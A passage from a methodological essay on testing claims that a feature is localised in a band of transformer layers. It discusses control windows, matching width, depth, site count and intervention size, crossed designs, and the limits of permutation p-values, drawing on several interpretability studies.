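Here R_T and R_O are the differences, in nats, between the unmodified model's log-probability and that of a guess on the target and off-target tasks, respectively. If these ranges are 4 nats and 1 nat in the last example, modifying the band lowers the log-probability by half the range on both tasks, and modifying the control lowers it by a quarter on both. Every s and the contrast are then zero. Zhang and Nanda rescale patching results similarly, dividing the logit difference that a patch restores by the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

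Small denominators are the main danger. Zhang and Nanda examined a metric, taken from earlier work on arithmetic in GPT-J, that divides by the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run. That probability was usually tiny, so dividing by it magnified the gaps between layers, which largely explains the metric's extremely sharp peak at some of them. Rescaling can't make up for a badly chosen off-target task, because R_O is small when the model can barely do the task. The simple ratio E(W)/D(W) is even worse, because D(W) approaches zero in exactly the windows that do little off-target damage.

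Rescaling also assumes that performance on both tasks falls in proportion to the damage. A task on which performance barely changes under light damage and then drops sharply would break that assumption. It is better to start with two tasks of similar format and difficulty, then report the contrast both in nats and as a share of the range. If the two results disagree, the claim depends on the choice of scale.

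### Bands that have no control

In a network of L layers, a band of width w that starts at layer s leaves s layers before it and L − s − w after it. A control of equal width that doesn't overlap the band exists only if one of these numbers is at least w. The two numbers add up to L − w, so a band wider than half the network can't have such a control.

A band that covers less than half the network may still have no control window, because a window of the same width may not fit on either side of it. In a 32-layer model, for example, a 12-layer band at layers 10 to 21 leaves only ten layers on each side. If a band of w layers covers at most a third of the network's L layers, a control always fits, because the larger side has at least (L − w)/2 layers, which is no less than w. Between a third and a half, it depends on where the band sits.

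The number of control windows can also be misleading, because they overlap. The invented band at layers 12 to 19 leaves 12 layers on each side, so an eight-layer window can start in five places below it and five above it. Any two windows on the same side share at least four layers, so at most two of the ten can be chosen without overlap.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) places the workspace band of Gemma-3-27B-IT, a 62-layer model, at layers 24 to 57. The band covers 34 layers, with 24 before it and four after, so no control window of the same width fits outside it. The same problem arises in the smaller Gemma-3-12B. The study tested whether concepts in this band help the model keep track of which entity fills which role. Removing ten selected directions for each input produced a deficit of 0.284, well above the threshold of 0.05 set in advance and above the effect of removing random subspaces.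 Random subspaces are a good control for the choice of directions, but they don't show whether these 34 layers matter more than others.

For a band this wide, a researcher can test sub-windows instead. For example, a four-layer window fits in 31 positions inside the Gemma band, 21 before it and one after it. The researcher intervenes on each window and checks whether S tends to be higher inside the band than outside.

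This tests a different claim, that typical pieces of the band matter more than typical pieces of the rest. If the band holds several copies of the feature, removing any four layers may have little effect even though the whole band is essential. If one sub-window accounts for nearly all of the effect, the original band was too wide. Repeating the test with two or three sizes of sub-window helps to tell these cases apart, as long as the researcher chooses the sizes beforehand.

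One shortcut is to compare the average per layer inside the band with the average per layer everywhere outside it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) does this with the number of workspace slots occupied at each layer of Ouro, a model that passes its input through the same layers several times. In the last pass, the 17 layers of the band averaged 22.3 occupied slots each, and the other 30 averaged 16.6. Comparing totals instead would have reversed the result, because the band had about 379 occupied slots and the layers outside it had 498.

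Dividing by the number of layers works for a count, which adds up over layers, but not for the effect of a joint intervention. *Accordion* (2026) shows this in another looped model, where removing layers 7 to 9 had an effect of 8.07 on the study's scale, while removing the nine layers from 10 to 18 had an effect of only 5.01. The layers also interact. Removing layers 13, 15 and 17 had an effect of 23.83, about sixteen times that of removing all the layers from 13 to 18 (1.45), perhaps because a clean gap disrupts the remaining layers less than losing every other update. The differences may be smaller in ordinary transformers, but a control for a consecutive band should still be consecutive, and no formula can correct for a difference in width.

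### How wide should a window be?

Windows of several layers became common through causal tracing, the method that Hase and colleagues later compared with editing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied causal tracing to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. Adding noise to the subject of each statement cut the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to 8.47%. Restoring the residual stream at one token and one layer could recover much of the lost probability. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward network generally had a negligible effect, unsurprisingly, since that output is only one update to the stream.

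Meng and colleagues restored ten feed-forward outputs at once, from four layers below a chosen layer to five above it, and plotted the result at the chosen layer. The highest average, 15.0%, came from the window centred on layer 17, at the last token of the subject. The peak plotted at layer 17 is therefore a result for layers 13 to 22 together, and Meng and colleagues did not claim more precision than that. They conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward networks could store a given fact equally well.

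Their curve already includes other windows for comparison, but those at the ends of the network were cut short. The window plotted at the last layer covers five layers instead of ten, and only 39 of the 48 points on such a curve represent full windows. The two ends are therefore unreliable as controls, though the shortened windows can't explain why the peak is higher than other full windows.

Later, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also restored runs of ten layers in GPT-J. Ten layers are more than a third of GPT-J's 28, compared with about a fifth of the earlier model's 48. A ten-layer band in the middle of GPT-J, at layers 9 to 18, would leave only nine layers on each side, so no control window of the same size would fit outside it.

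Zhang and Nanda tested how much a window's width contributes to a peak. They restored the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, summed the single-layer effects over each window, and compared the sums with the effects of restoring the same layers together. For windows of three, five and ten layers, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the sums. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak around layer 15.

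Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers can give a larger peak than restoring layers one at a time. Restoring several neighbouring layers may stop corrupted information from passing through the window, which a single restored layer can't do. The larger peak would then be partly a product of the method. Several layers may also perform a computation together that none of them performs alone, in which case the larger peak reflects something real about the model. Zhang and Nanda do not settle how much each contributes. They advise starting with single layers and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

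The type of corruption mattered more than the window's width. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a different one instead of adding noise to it, the peak around layer 16 no longer stood out. Across window sizes, adding noise gave peaks two to five times higher than replacing the subject did. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J the order reversed, so neither method reliably gives higher peaks.

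In a matched-window test, any inflation that width adds equally to every window's effect cancels in the contrast. But the joint effects in *Accordion* depended strongly on which layers were involved, so there is no reason to expect equal inflation everywhere. Contrasts from ten-layer and three-layer windows therefore measure different things, and a researcher who tries many widths and reports only the best one has had extra chances to get a positive result.

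More recent studies have mostly kept windows small. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) found only marginal effects when it patched one layer at a time, so it patched two-by-two blocks in its grid of hidden states. It went no larger because these blocks were enough and larger windows might inflate the localisation. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows that a wider window can hide how an effect is spread across layers. It blocked attention links between a marker token and a description, and measured how often the model then relied on a name instead. Blocking the links in layer 13, 14, 16 or 17 alone raised that rate by at least three points, but no single layer reproduced the effect of a four-layer window. The paper concludes that several layers read the name redundantly, each carrying part of the effect.

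An effect from the whole window supports a claim about the window, even if each layer looks weak when tested alone. The single-layer results are still worth reporting alongside it. A sensible width is the smallest that gives a measurable effect on the data used to choose the band, and every control window should have the same width.

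## What has to be matched besides the number of layers?

Two windows of equal width can still differ in ways that change the result. One may sit closer to the output or contain a different mix of layer types. The same intervention may change the residual stream more in one window than in the other, or use a direction that fits only one of them. Disturbing one window may impair everything the model does, while removing the other may have little effect. The number of layers intervened on can also differ, if the researcher intervenes at several layers in one window and only one in the other.

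The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps*, by James Henry (May 2026), had a mismatch of this last kind in a control that seemed to confirm its way of choosing layers. Version 2, from August 2026, corrected the control. The advantage disappeared, and Henry withdrew the result.

### Number of sites and depth

Henry wanted to know at which layer to read a concept such as sentiment, negation or urgency. The study covers 17 concepts in 29 models, which makes 493 cases. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of passages on the same topic, one that expresses the concept and one meant not to. The concept's direction at a layer is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, scaled to length one:

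u = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖.

A separation score measures how far apart the two groups lie at each layer, relative to their spread. The score rises and falls with depth, and the method cuts the network into segments at the low points between peaks. On average, a concept has 2.21 segments in a model.

The direction turns a great deal within a segment. The average cosine between the directions at a segment's first and last layers was 0.285, where 1 would mean no turning. Henry therefore takes the direction from the segment's last layer, where most of the turning is over, and removes it at the next layer, called the handoff layer. If the segment runs to the end of the network, the handoff layer is the last layer.

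To test the choice of handoff layers, Henry removed the direction at all of a concept's handoff layers at once and measured the remaining separation at the model's final layer. In 341 of 493 cases (69.2%), this left less separation than removing it at the segments' peaks. But a handoff layer is never earlier than the peak of its segment, and a later ablation leaves fewer layers that can rebuild the separation before it is measured. Later layers therefore have an advantage in this test whether or not the direction has settled there.

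The first version's depth-matched control was meant to remove this advantage. Henry picked another layer after the segment, as close as possible in relative depth to the handoff layer, and removed the direction estimated there. On the current data, the handoff layers beat this control in 361 of 382 cases, by an average of 41.9 percentage points of separation.

The two arms were not comparable because Henry had ablated every handoff layer in one arm, an average of 2.57 per case, and only a single layer in the other. The control was also meant to hold depth constant, but that single layer was matched only to the shallowest handoff layer. Its mean relative depth was 0.363, compared with 0.639 for the handoff layers overall and 0.958 for the deepest ones. For version 2, Henry gave each handoff layer its own control layer.

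| Control in *Geometric Evolution Maps* | Cases in which the handoff layers did better | Mean advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, matched to the shallowest handoff layer | 361 of 382 (94.5%) | +41.9 |
| One layer for each handoff layer | 263 of 493 (53.3%) | −5.7 |

A test on the 29 models' individual win rates found no difference from chance (p = 0.456), and Henry withdrew the claim that the settled direction gives the handoff layer an advantage beyond its depth. The average is negative mostly because of two GPT-2 models in which ablating the handoff layers increased separation. Without those two models the average is +1.9, so the negative average doesn't mean that the controls won.

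The corrected comparison includes 111 cases that the first one skipped because no later layer was available as a control. Those cases can't explain the reversal, because even if the handoff layers had lost all 111, their 263 wins would be only 69% of the original 382 cases, far below 94.5%. Henry corrected the number of sites and their depth together, so it is less clear which mismatch mattered more. Only two cases had one site in both arms of the first comparison, and Henry could include them only because of a defect in one model's stored data.

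The corrected control also has problems, because a concept's deepest segment always runs to the last layer, leaving no later layer to serve as its control. Henry therefore took the control from inside the segment in 453 of the 493 cases. In the other 40, the handoff layers beat the control 16 times, but 17 of those 40 cases come from the model with the defective data. When four models with known measurement problems are excluded, the handoff layers beat the control in 260 of 425 cases (p = 0.037). Henry tried eight combinations of exclusion rule and statistical test, and only this one gave a p-value below 0.05, so he claims no remaining advantage for the handoff layers.

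Each control was also the nearest available layer, and often a close neighbour. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and the direction changes fairly little across a segment's boundary (an average cosine of 0.828 where the comparison is informative), so we should expect two such layers to give similar results. The near tie is therefore good evidence that the exact handoff layer isn't special, but much weaker evidence about whether the region around it is special.

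Matching the number of sites is easy for a band of layers. The researcher counts every layer the intervention alters and uses the same number in each window. A mismatch usually favours the arm with more sites, although Henry also found models in which ablating every site had less effect than ablating only the best one.

Depth can't be matched, because a control at exactly the band's depth would be the band itself. The best remedy is to place one control before the band and one after it. If effects grow steadily towards the output, the later control will show a larger effect than the band, and if they shrink steadily, the earlier control will. If the band shows a larger effect than both controls, a steady trend can't be the explanation, but a general peak in the middle of the network still could be. The off-target task helps to detect such a peak.

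### Size of the change

The length of the residual stream's vector can vary considerably with depth. Suppose it is 50 at layer 5 and 200 at layer 25. A steering vector of length 10 then changes the stream by 20% at layer 5 and by 5% at layer 25. If the claimed band is the early one, it may look more important only because it received the larger dose. The relative size of an intervention is

r = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖,

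where h is the stream before the change and h′ the stream after it. When steering, a researcher can choose the strength in each window so that r is the same. A long stream is not always a robust one, however, because a few large and nearly constant coordinates may account for most of its length. It can then be better to measure the change against the stream's normal variation along the steering direction, for example by moving it two standard deviations in every window.

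Ablation offers less control. Removing a direction d changes the stream by |h·d|, and removing a layer's update changes it by ‖f(h)‖, so the model's own activations set the dose. The researcher can still report r for every window, or weaken the intervention where r is large by removing only a fraction α of the component:

h′ = h − α(h·d)d.

A study of attention heads shows how much the choice of matching variable can matter. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) trained small networks around a single frozen layer of the 60-layer language model Gemma 4 31B to manipulate cubes in simulation. The system succeeded in 63.3% of 30 episodes. Zeroing head 28 of layer 26 reduced success by 53.3 points, to 10.0%. Bektursun compared this drop with those from several sets of control heads in the same layer.

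| Control heads in layer 26 | Mean drop in success, in points | Head 28's drop divided by the controls' |
|---|---|---|
| Head 5, which does little token copying in English text | 16.7 | 3.2 |
| Three heads closest in activation norm | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| Three heads closest in output-projection norm | 45.6 | 1.2 |

The activation norm is the size of what a head computes, and the output-projection norm is the size of the weights through which the head writes to the residual stream. Head 28 looks nearly three times as important as its controls when they are matched on activation norm. Matching on output-projection norm instead removes most of that difference.

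The evidence that head 28 matters because it writes through large weights is thin. In a regression across all 32 heads of the layer, the output-projection norm did not predict the damage (p = 0.75). The ratio of 1.2 depends on two of the three control heads, which each did more damage than head 28 (56.7 and 60.0 points). The third must have done only about 20 points of damage. With 30 episodes per condition, one episode changes the score by more than three points, so all these ratios are rough. When Bektursun retrained the system with five random seeds, the ratio between head 28 and head 5 averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20.

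Head 28 ranked fourth of the 32 heads, which is a more reliable summary because it doesn't depend on the measure used to pick the three closest heads. A test with windows should similarly show the effect of every admissible window alongside the matched comparison. If researchers do match on size, they have to choose the measure before seeing the results, since the same ablation here could support a ratio of 3.2 or 1.2.

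Matching on update size can also remove part of the effect under study. If a band represents sentiment by writing a large update, comparing it only with windows that write equally large updates discounts some of what makes it important. A localisation claim requires the band to matter more than other windows in an unmatched comparison. If the matched comparison doesn't also show that the band matters more than its update size would suggest, general disruption becomes a more plausible explanation.

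### What the layers contain

Layers in the same model aren't always built alike. Bektursun notes that in Gemma 4 31B, every sixth layer starting with layer 5 has global attention, which can reach any earlier token. The other layers can look back over only 1,024 tokens. A band at layers 26 to 29 contains one global layer, layer 29, while a control at layers 30 to 33 contains none. For this reason alone, ablating the band could do more damage than ablating the control on a task that needs information from far back in a long text.

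Moving the window by a multiple of six layers fixes this. Layers 20 to 23 and 32 to 35 each contain one global layer, in the same position as in the band. A window of exactly six layers always contains one global layer, wherever it starts. In models that alternate between two types of attention, the window should move by an even number of layers.

The intervention should also act on the same parts of each layer. If a researcher removes only the feed-forward updates in the band but entire layers in the control, the control intervention will probably do more damage, and the comparison may hide a real effect in the band. Even when the total damage is similar, the kind of damage can differ. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time, in five models with about a billion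 parameters each. Another language model then checked the damaged models' answers for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. These symptoms are used only to describe the text, and the paper does not claim that the models have aphasia.

At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after damage to attention and in 59.4% after damage to feed-forward networks. The mix of symptoms differed more clearly. Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic answers, and attention damage led to relatively more problems with word sounds and fluency. The lesions compared were in the same model, at the same layer and of the same severity, so differences in depth or in the share of weights removed can't explain the contrast. The distance between the two symptom profiles was modest (3.73 percentage points, or 8.05 when the whole matrix was zeroed). Still,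 a researcher who used fluency as the target task could mistake a difference between components for a difference between bands.

### Whether the direction fits the control window

Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness showed that an edit can fail in a control location because it suits that location badly. The turning that Henry measured shows how serious this can be for directions carried from one layer to another. Suppose a concept's direction in the band and its direction in the control window have a cosine of 0.285, the average between the two ends of a segment. Removing the band's direction in the control window then leaves

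√(1 − 0.285²) ≈ 0.96

of the distance between the averages of the two groups. The intervention hardly touches the concept there, so the control would show almost no effect even if its layers mattered as much as the band. This mismatch favours the claim.

The researcher should therefore re-estimate the direction at every layer, using the same method and examples. This removes one bias but can introduce another, because some layers allow a better estimate than others. If the two groups of examples are far apart in the band and close together in the control, the control's direction will be noisier and removing it will be less effective. Henry re-estimated the direction at each layer for a separate test against random windows, and points out that such a test measures the layer and the quality of the estimate together.

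A simple check on a direction estimate is to split the examples in half, estimate the direction from each half and compute the cosine between the two. At the layers where separation peaked, this cosine averaged 0.970 in seven models but only 0.760 in gemma-2-2b. A weak estimate can make an ablation useless. In the companion study that Henry cites, removing the estimated direction from GPT-2 cut a probe's score from 0.995 to 0.64, where chance is 0.5. In gemma-2-2b, the score was still about 0.95 after the removal, so the concept was clearly present and the ablation had missed most of it.

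More examples can improve the estimate. The companion study fitted the agreement between halves with the curve

cos(n) = 1 / (1 + c/n),

where n is the number of passage pairs and c measures how noisy the estimate is. The median value of c was about 49 for gemma-2-2b and 3.3 for GPT-2, so gemma-2-2b would need roughly 15 times as many pairs for an equally stable direction. These figures describe differences between models, and Henry did not measure agreement at every layer. A researcher who compares windows should do so, and should either collect more examples or drop a control whose direction is much less stable than the band's.

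### General damage

The specificity measure S can mislead when the two tasks respond to damage at different rates. A researcher can avoid this by adjusting the strength of the intervention until the off-target loss is the same in every window, and then comparing only the target losses. If ablating the band raises the off-target loss by 0.3 nats, the researcher strengthens or weakens the ablation in each control window until it also raises that loss by 0.3 nats.

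If the damage is purely general, so that E(W) = a·g(W) and D(W) = b·g(W) as before, equal values of D imply equal values of E, whatever a and b are. A larger target loss in the band than in a control window with the same D would mean that something other than general damage contributes to it. This holds even if the losses aren't proportional to the damage, as long as both rise with it.

Matching the off-target loss requires an intervention with adjustable strength. A researcher can remove part of each layer's update by setting h′ = h + (1 − α)f(h), or zero a fraction of the weights, as Roll and colleagues did. Some windows may never reach the required loss, even at full strength. Roll and colleagues found that lesions in roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect on symptoms, and that ablating any single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms. The method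 also fails when the off-target loss in the band is close to zero, because many strengths in the control would match it.

Researchers usually can't match windows on both the damage done and the size of the change to activations. If a control window is robust, they must change its activations more to do the same damage, which undoes any matching on r. They can run the two comparisons separately, and a band that stands out in both has much stronger support than one that stands out only in the comparison that favours it.

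### Controls that leave the layers alone

Random directions are among the most common controls in this field, but they can't show that a band matters more than other layers. The same is true of the random subspaces used to test Gemma's workspace band. Each common control tests a different part of a localisation claim.

| Control | What varies | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction in the band | The direction | Whether this direction matters more than others there |
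| Other heads in the same layers | The component | Whether these heads matter more than their neighbours |
| Off-target task | The task | Whether the damage is specific to the feature |
| Control window | The layers | Whether these layers matter more than others |

*Geometric Evolution Maps* found that the choice of direction clearly mattered, but it found no reliable advantage for the handoff layer once depth and number of sites were matched. Removing a concept's direction at a handoff layer reduced separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In each of 472 cases, removing the concept's direction reduced separation more than removing any of the ten random directions Henry tried. This perfect record is slightly less impressive because the analysis left out 21 cases in which removing the concept's direction did not reduce separation at all.

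A random direction is a weak control because, in a space of d dimensions, its expected squared cosine with any fixed direction is only 1/d. The models in this study had between 512 and 5,120 dimensions, so the expected values range from about 0.2% down to 0.02%, and the measured 0.07% falls in that range. Henry's median ratio between the two effects was 2,552, but the ratio roughly doubles when the number of dimensions doubles, so Henry does not treat it as a measure of how strongly a model represents a concept.

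A vision model shows more clearly why this control can't select a layer. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained linear probes on a vision transformer to estimate how far away the surface in each image patch was. The study tested 13 positions, the initial embedding and the output of each of the 12 layers. Removing the probe's direction raised its error by 49% to 165%, depending on the position. Removing random directions generally had very little effect. The paper puts that effect at under 1%, but its own table implies about 9% at the embedding.

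The probe's direction beat random directions at all 13 positions. A researcher who had tested only layers 5 to 8 could have presented the result as evidence for that band, and one who had tested only layers 1 to 4 could have done the same for theirs. The size of the effect doesn't identify a band either. Removing the direction raised the error by only 49% at layer 6, where the probe was close to its best, but by 153% at the embedding, where the probe was much worse.

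These percentages are weak evidence about the layers. A linear probe predicts w·h + b, where w is its weight vector and b is a constant. Removing the component of h along w makes w·h′ zero, so the probe predicts b for every patch. The new error therefore depends only on how well b fits the images. Sanghavi suggests that layer 6 may spread the information over several directions, but the error would also increase less if b happened to be closer to the typical distance. The paper acknowledges that the ablation shows only that the direction matters to the probe, not that the model uses it to classify images.

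### If layers are never interchangeable

Even with all these precautions, someone could object that no control window is a fair comparison, because layers at different depths do different work. Roll and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. Dropped function words and shortened sentences were most common after lesions in the earliest layers, and several problems with meaning were concentrated in the first half of the network. False starts and errors in word sounds peaked around 60% of the way through. Roll and colleagues scaled each symptom to its own minimum and maximum, so these results show where a symptom peaks but not how common it is.

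Late lesions are a particular problem because their effects are weak. If a model tolerates almost any damage in its last third, lesioning nearly any earlier band will have a larger effect than lesioning a control band there. In the invented example with film reviews, the late control at layers 22 to 29 of 32 would fall almost entirely in that third, so the early control would be the more demanding comparison.

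Control windows are still useful even though layers differ in function. A localisation claim already assumes that layers differ, and the controls test whether they differ for this feature in the way the claim predicts. A control window doesn't need to have the same function as the band, but the test should be able to detect the feature there if it is present. Ordinary controls can leave this in doubt, because a weak effect may mean either that the feature is absent or that the window is hard to disrupt.

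A crossed design reduces this doubt by using two features with different claimed bands. Suppose one claim places grammatical number in layers 4 to 7 and another places sentiment in layers 16 to 19. The researcher applies the same intervention to each band and measures both tasks each time. Each band then serves as the control for the other, and we already expect intervening on either band to have a large effect on one of the tasks. Neuropsychologists call the predicted pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to each area impairs the ability associated with it more.

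The losses below, in nats, are invented.

| Window | Loss on number | Loss on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 4–7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Layers 16–19 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

A difference in fragility can't produce this pattern. If layers 4 to 7 were simply more fragile, damaging them would hurt both tasks more than damaging layers 16 to 19 would. This holds even if one task is much more sensitive than the other, as long as both get worse with more damage. The crossed pattern avoids the scale problem that affects S.

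However, the losses must cross, so that a different band matters more for each task. If ablating layers 16 to 19 caused a loss of only 0.4 nats on sentiment, ablating layers 4 to 7 would be worse for both tasks. The difference in differences would still be large, at (1.9 − 0.5) − (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.2 nats, but a more fragile early band and a more sensitive number task could explain it. The crossing must also hold on held-out data for both tasks. If a researcher chooses each band because it had the largest effect on its own task, noise alone can produce a crossing in the same data.

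The argument assumes that general damage varies along a single scale. If early and late lesions disrupt different general abilities, and the two tasks depend on those abilities to different degrees, early lesions can hurt one task more and late lesions the other, even though neither band is specific to its feature. In the example, early lesions might disrupt how the model processes short function words, which the number task depends on, while late lesions might disrupt how it prepares an answer, which could matter more for sentiment. Using the same texts and answer format for both tasks makes this less likely. A third, off-target task, such as classifying the genre, can also help.

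A double dissociation shows that the two tasks depend on the two bands to different degrees, but it doesn't prove that the model has two separate modules. Roll and colleagues cite 1993 work by Plaut and Shallice, who found that graded damage to a small neural network could produce crossed deficits without separate modules.

The design also assumes that the intervention works equally well in both bands. This is doubtful when the researcher removes a separate direction for each feature. Sentiment's direction may be easy to estimate in layers 16 to 19 and noisy in layers 4 to 7, with the reverse for number. Each ablation would then work best in the band where its direction is estimated well, and the losses could cross even if both bands mattered equally for both features. Removing whole updates avoids this bias but does more general damage. If the researcher removes directions instead, the estimates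 from two halves of the data should agree about equally well for both features in both bands.

A crossed design with two bands compares only those bands. Layers 10 to 13 could matter more than either band for both number and sentiment, and the result would look the same. To support the claim that sentiment depends more on layers 16 to 19 than on other layers, the researcher still has to test windows in the rest of the network.

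## How much can so few windows prove?

A network of L layers contains L − w + 1 windows of width w, so the 32-layer example with a claimed band at layers 12 to 19 has 25 eight-layer windows. Only ten of them avoid the band, and at most two of those ten can be chosen without overlap. There are far more sets of attention heads. Huang could draw 1,000 random sets of five heads because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 481 million such sets.

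### The smallest possible p-value

Suppose the band has no special role, so that it is equally likely to take any place when we rank it and its m controls by specificity S. If k controls score at least as high as the band, the band comes in place k + 1. The probability of a place that good or better is

p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

Even when the band beats every control (k = 0), p can't fall below 1/(m + 1). That minimum is 1/11, or about 0.09, with ten controls and 1/3 with two disjoint controls. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 controls. An 80-layer model divides into exactly 20 four-layer windows, enough for one band and 19 disjoint controls, but with eight-layer windows the model would need 160 layers. The 12-layer model in *Copying Before Suppression* divides into only four disjoint three-layer windows, so p can't be lower than 1/4. The study's chosen band, layers 3 to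 5, ranked third of the four, which gives p = 3/4.

The share of controls that match or beat the band, k/m, is not a valid p-value. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that k/m only estimates a probability, and a test that ignores the error in the estimate usually gives too many false positives. At a threshold α, the actual false positive rate is (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With α = 0.05, the rate is 1/11, or about 9%, for ten controls and 33% for two. Using k/m can also produce p-values of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth calculate that 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes would yield about 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them.

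Drawing more windows at random doesn't help once every distinct window has been used. If a researcher draws 1,000 times from the ten controls and the band beats the control every time, the formula seems to give 1/1,001, but the draws contain only ten different comparisons. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the draws all differ from one another and from the original (here, the band). If the draws can also land on the band itself, about 91 of the 1,000 will. Each counts as a tie, which brings p back to about 0.09.

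Even 1/11 is optimistic, because overlapping windows tend to have similar scores. If ablating layers 0 to 7 has a small effect, ablating layers 1 to 8 probably does too. In the extreme case, the five early windows all share one score and the five late windows share another. The band is then compared with only two distinct scores, so it ranks first by chance a third of the time. If the ten controls varied independently, it would rank first one time in eleven. Real networks should fall between these two cases, so 1/3 is the safer figure.

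Ranks don't reflect the size of the gap, which was large in the invented example about film reviews (an S of 1.5 nats in the band and 0.1 in both controls). Turning a gap into a probability requires knowing how much S varies between ordinary windows, and two controls provide almost no information about that. Since both scored 0.1, their estimated spread is zero, and any gap would look infinitely significant. If they had scored 0.1 and 0.5, a t-test that assumes a bell curve would give a p-value of about 0.09 for a band at 1.5. With so few windows, the scores themselves are more informative than a p-value.

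### More prompts and more models

More prompts make each window's score more precise, but they don't add windows. If S varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 nats, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.2 nats and 10,000 prompts give 0.02. *Copying Before Suppression* used 300 prompts in each of its four windows. With 30,000 per window, it would have measured the same four effects more precisely.

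A test across prompts can easily produce a p-value of 10⁻²⁰ for the difference between a band and one control. This would show that the two windows differ on prompts of that kind, but any two windows probably differ a little, and a test with enough prompts will detect it. More prompts do make the ranking of windows more reliable, because noise can put the band in the wrong place. Once the order is clear, more prompts can't strengthen the ranking result, because its smallest possible p-value depends on the number of windows.

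A general claim, for example that language models handle sentiment in their middle layers, needs evidence from several models. If a researcher fixes a band in each of three models beforehand, and each model has two disjoint controls, the probability that the band comes first in all three by chance is (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 0.04. With six models, the probability that it comes first in at least five is 13/729, or about 0.02. These calculations treat the models as independent, which is doubtful for models of the same family trained on much the same text. Replication also can't remove a bias that all the models share. If middle layers are more fragile in every model, a middle band may come first every time.

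Testing more features in one model adds less evidence than testing the same number independently, because results within a model can be correlated. Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* compares handoff layers with peak layers. The handoff layers won for all 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and three other models, but for only one of the 17 in GPT-2. Henry therefore tested the win rates of the 29 models instead of the 493 separate cases, which gave p = 0.0013. Treating the 341 wins as independent coin tosses would have given a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. Neither figure accounts for the advantage handoff layers get from being later in the network. A companion paper by Henry reports nearly the same win rate, 304 of 442 cases. Henry warns that this is not a replication, because both papers use the same stored results and all 26 models in the companion paper are among the original 29.

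### Shuffling layers and shifting windows

A researcher with too few windows could instead compare the band's average single-layer effect with averages over random sets of eight layers. Thirty-two layers form about 10.5 million such sets. If neighbouring layers behave alike, however, this comparison makes a contiguous band look special far too easily.

In a hypothetical 12-layer model, ablating layer 4, 5, 6 or 7 raises the loss by 1 nat, and ablating any other layer leaves it unchanged. The claimed band is layers 4 to 6, whose effects total 3 nats. Of the 220 possible sets of three layers, four reach that total, so shuffling the layers gives p = 4/220, or 0.018. Of the ten windows of three consecutive layers, two (4 to 6 and 5 to 7) reach it, so shifting the window gives p = 2/10, or 0.2. The shuffle tests the hypothesis that the effects are in random order across the layers. Rejecting that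 hypothesis shows that large effects sit next to each other, which we should expect in any network whose neighbouring layers are similar.

The size of the error depends on how strong the resemblance is. If the effects of two layers in the same window have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of a window's average is roughly

1 + (w − 1)ρ

times what the shuffle assumes. For w = 8 and ρ = 0.5 this factor is 4.5, so the standard deviation is 2.1 times as large. A band that stands two standard deviations above the shuffled average (p ≈ 0.02) is then less than one real standard deviation above it (p ≈ 0.17).

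*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found this kind of resemblance by skipping layers one at a time. The layers that most disturbed later computation when skipped formed an unbroken or nearly unbroken band away from both ends of the network.

Shifting the whole window changes only its position, preserving its width, the order of its layers and their similarity to neighbouring layers. The intervention also still applies to all the layers in the window together. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* shifts its windows one layer at a time and reruns the model at each position, so the results include interactions between layers.

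A shifting test can include windows that overlap the band. In the 32-layer example, this makes the smallest possible p-value 1/25, or 0.04. The formula is exact if the band's position can be treated as a random pick from the 25. A band will seldom reach this minimum, because a window one layer away shares seven of its eight layers and may well score higher. Letting windows wrap around from the last layer to the first would raise the number of positions to 32, but a window made of layers 28 to 31 and 0 to 3 combines the two ends of the network, which nobody would propose as a band.

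### Choosing the band and testing it on the same data

These p-values are valid only if the researcher fixed the band without looking at the effects. If the researcher instead picks the window with the largest effect, its effect exceeds every control's by construction, so a p-value of 1/11 is not evidence that the feature lives there.

Choosing the layer with the largest measured effect also inflates the size of that effect. Suppose that ablating any of 32 layers does the same damage, and that each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.2 nats. The highest of the 32 measurements will exceed the true value by about 0.4 nats on average. If the researcher measures that layer again on new prompts, the excess should disappear.

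Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this inflation for probes. They studied six networks that process EEG, the electrical activity recorded from a person's scalp. They used three data sets and tested each network both with its trained weights and with random ones, which makes 36 combinations. In each, they trained a probe at every stage of the network and calculated

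π = (highest test score at any stage) − (test score of the stage that did best on validation data).

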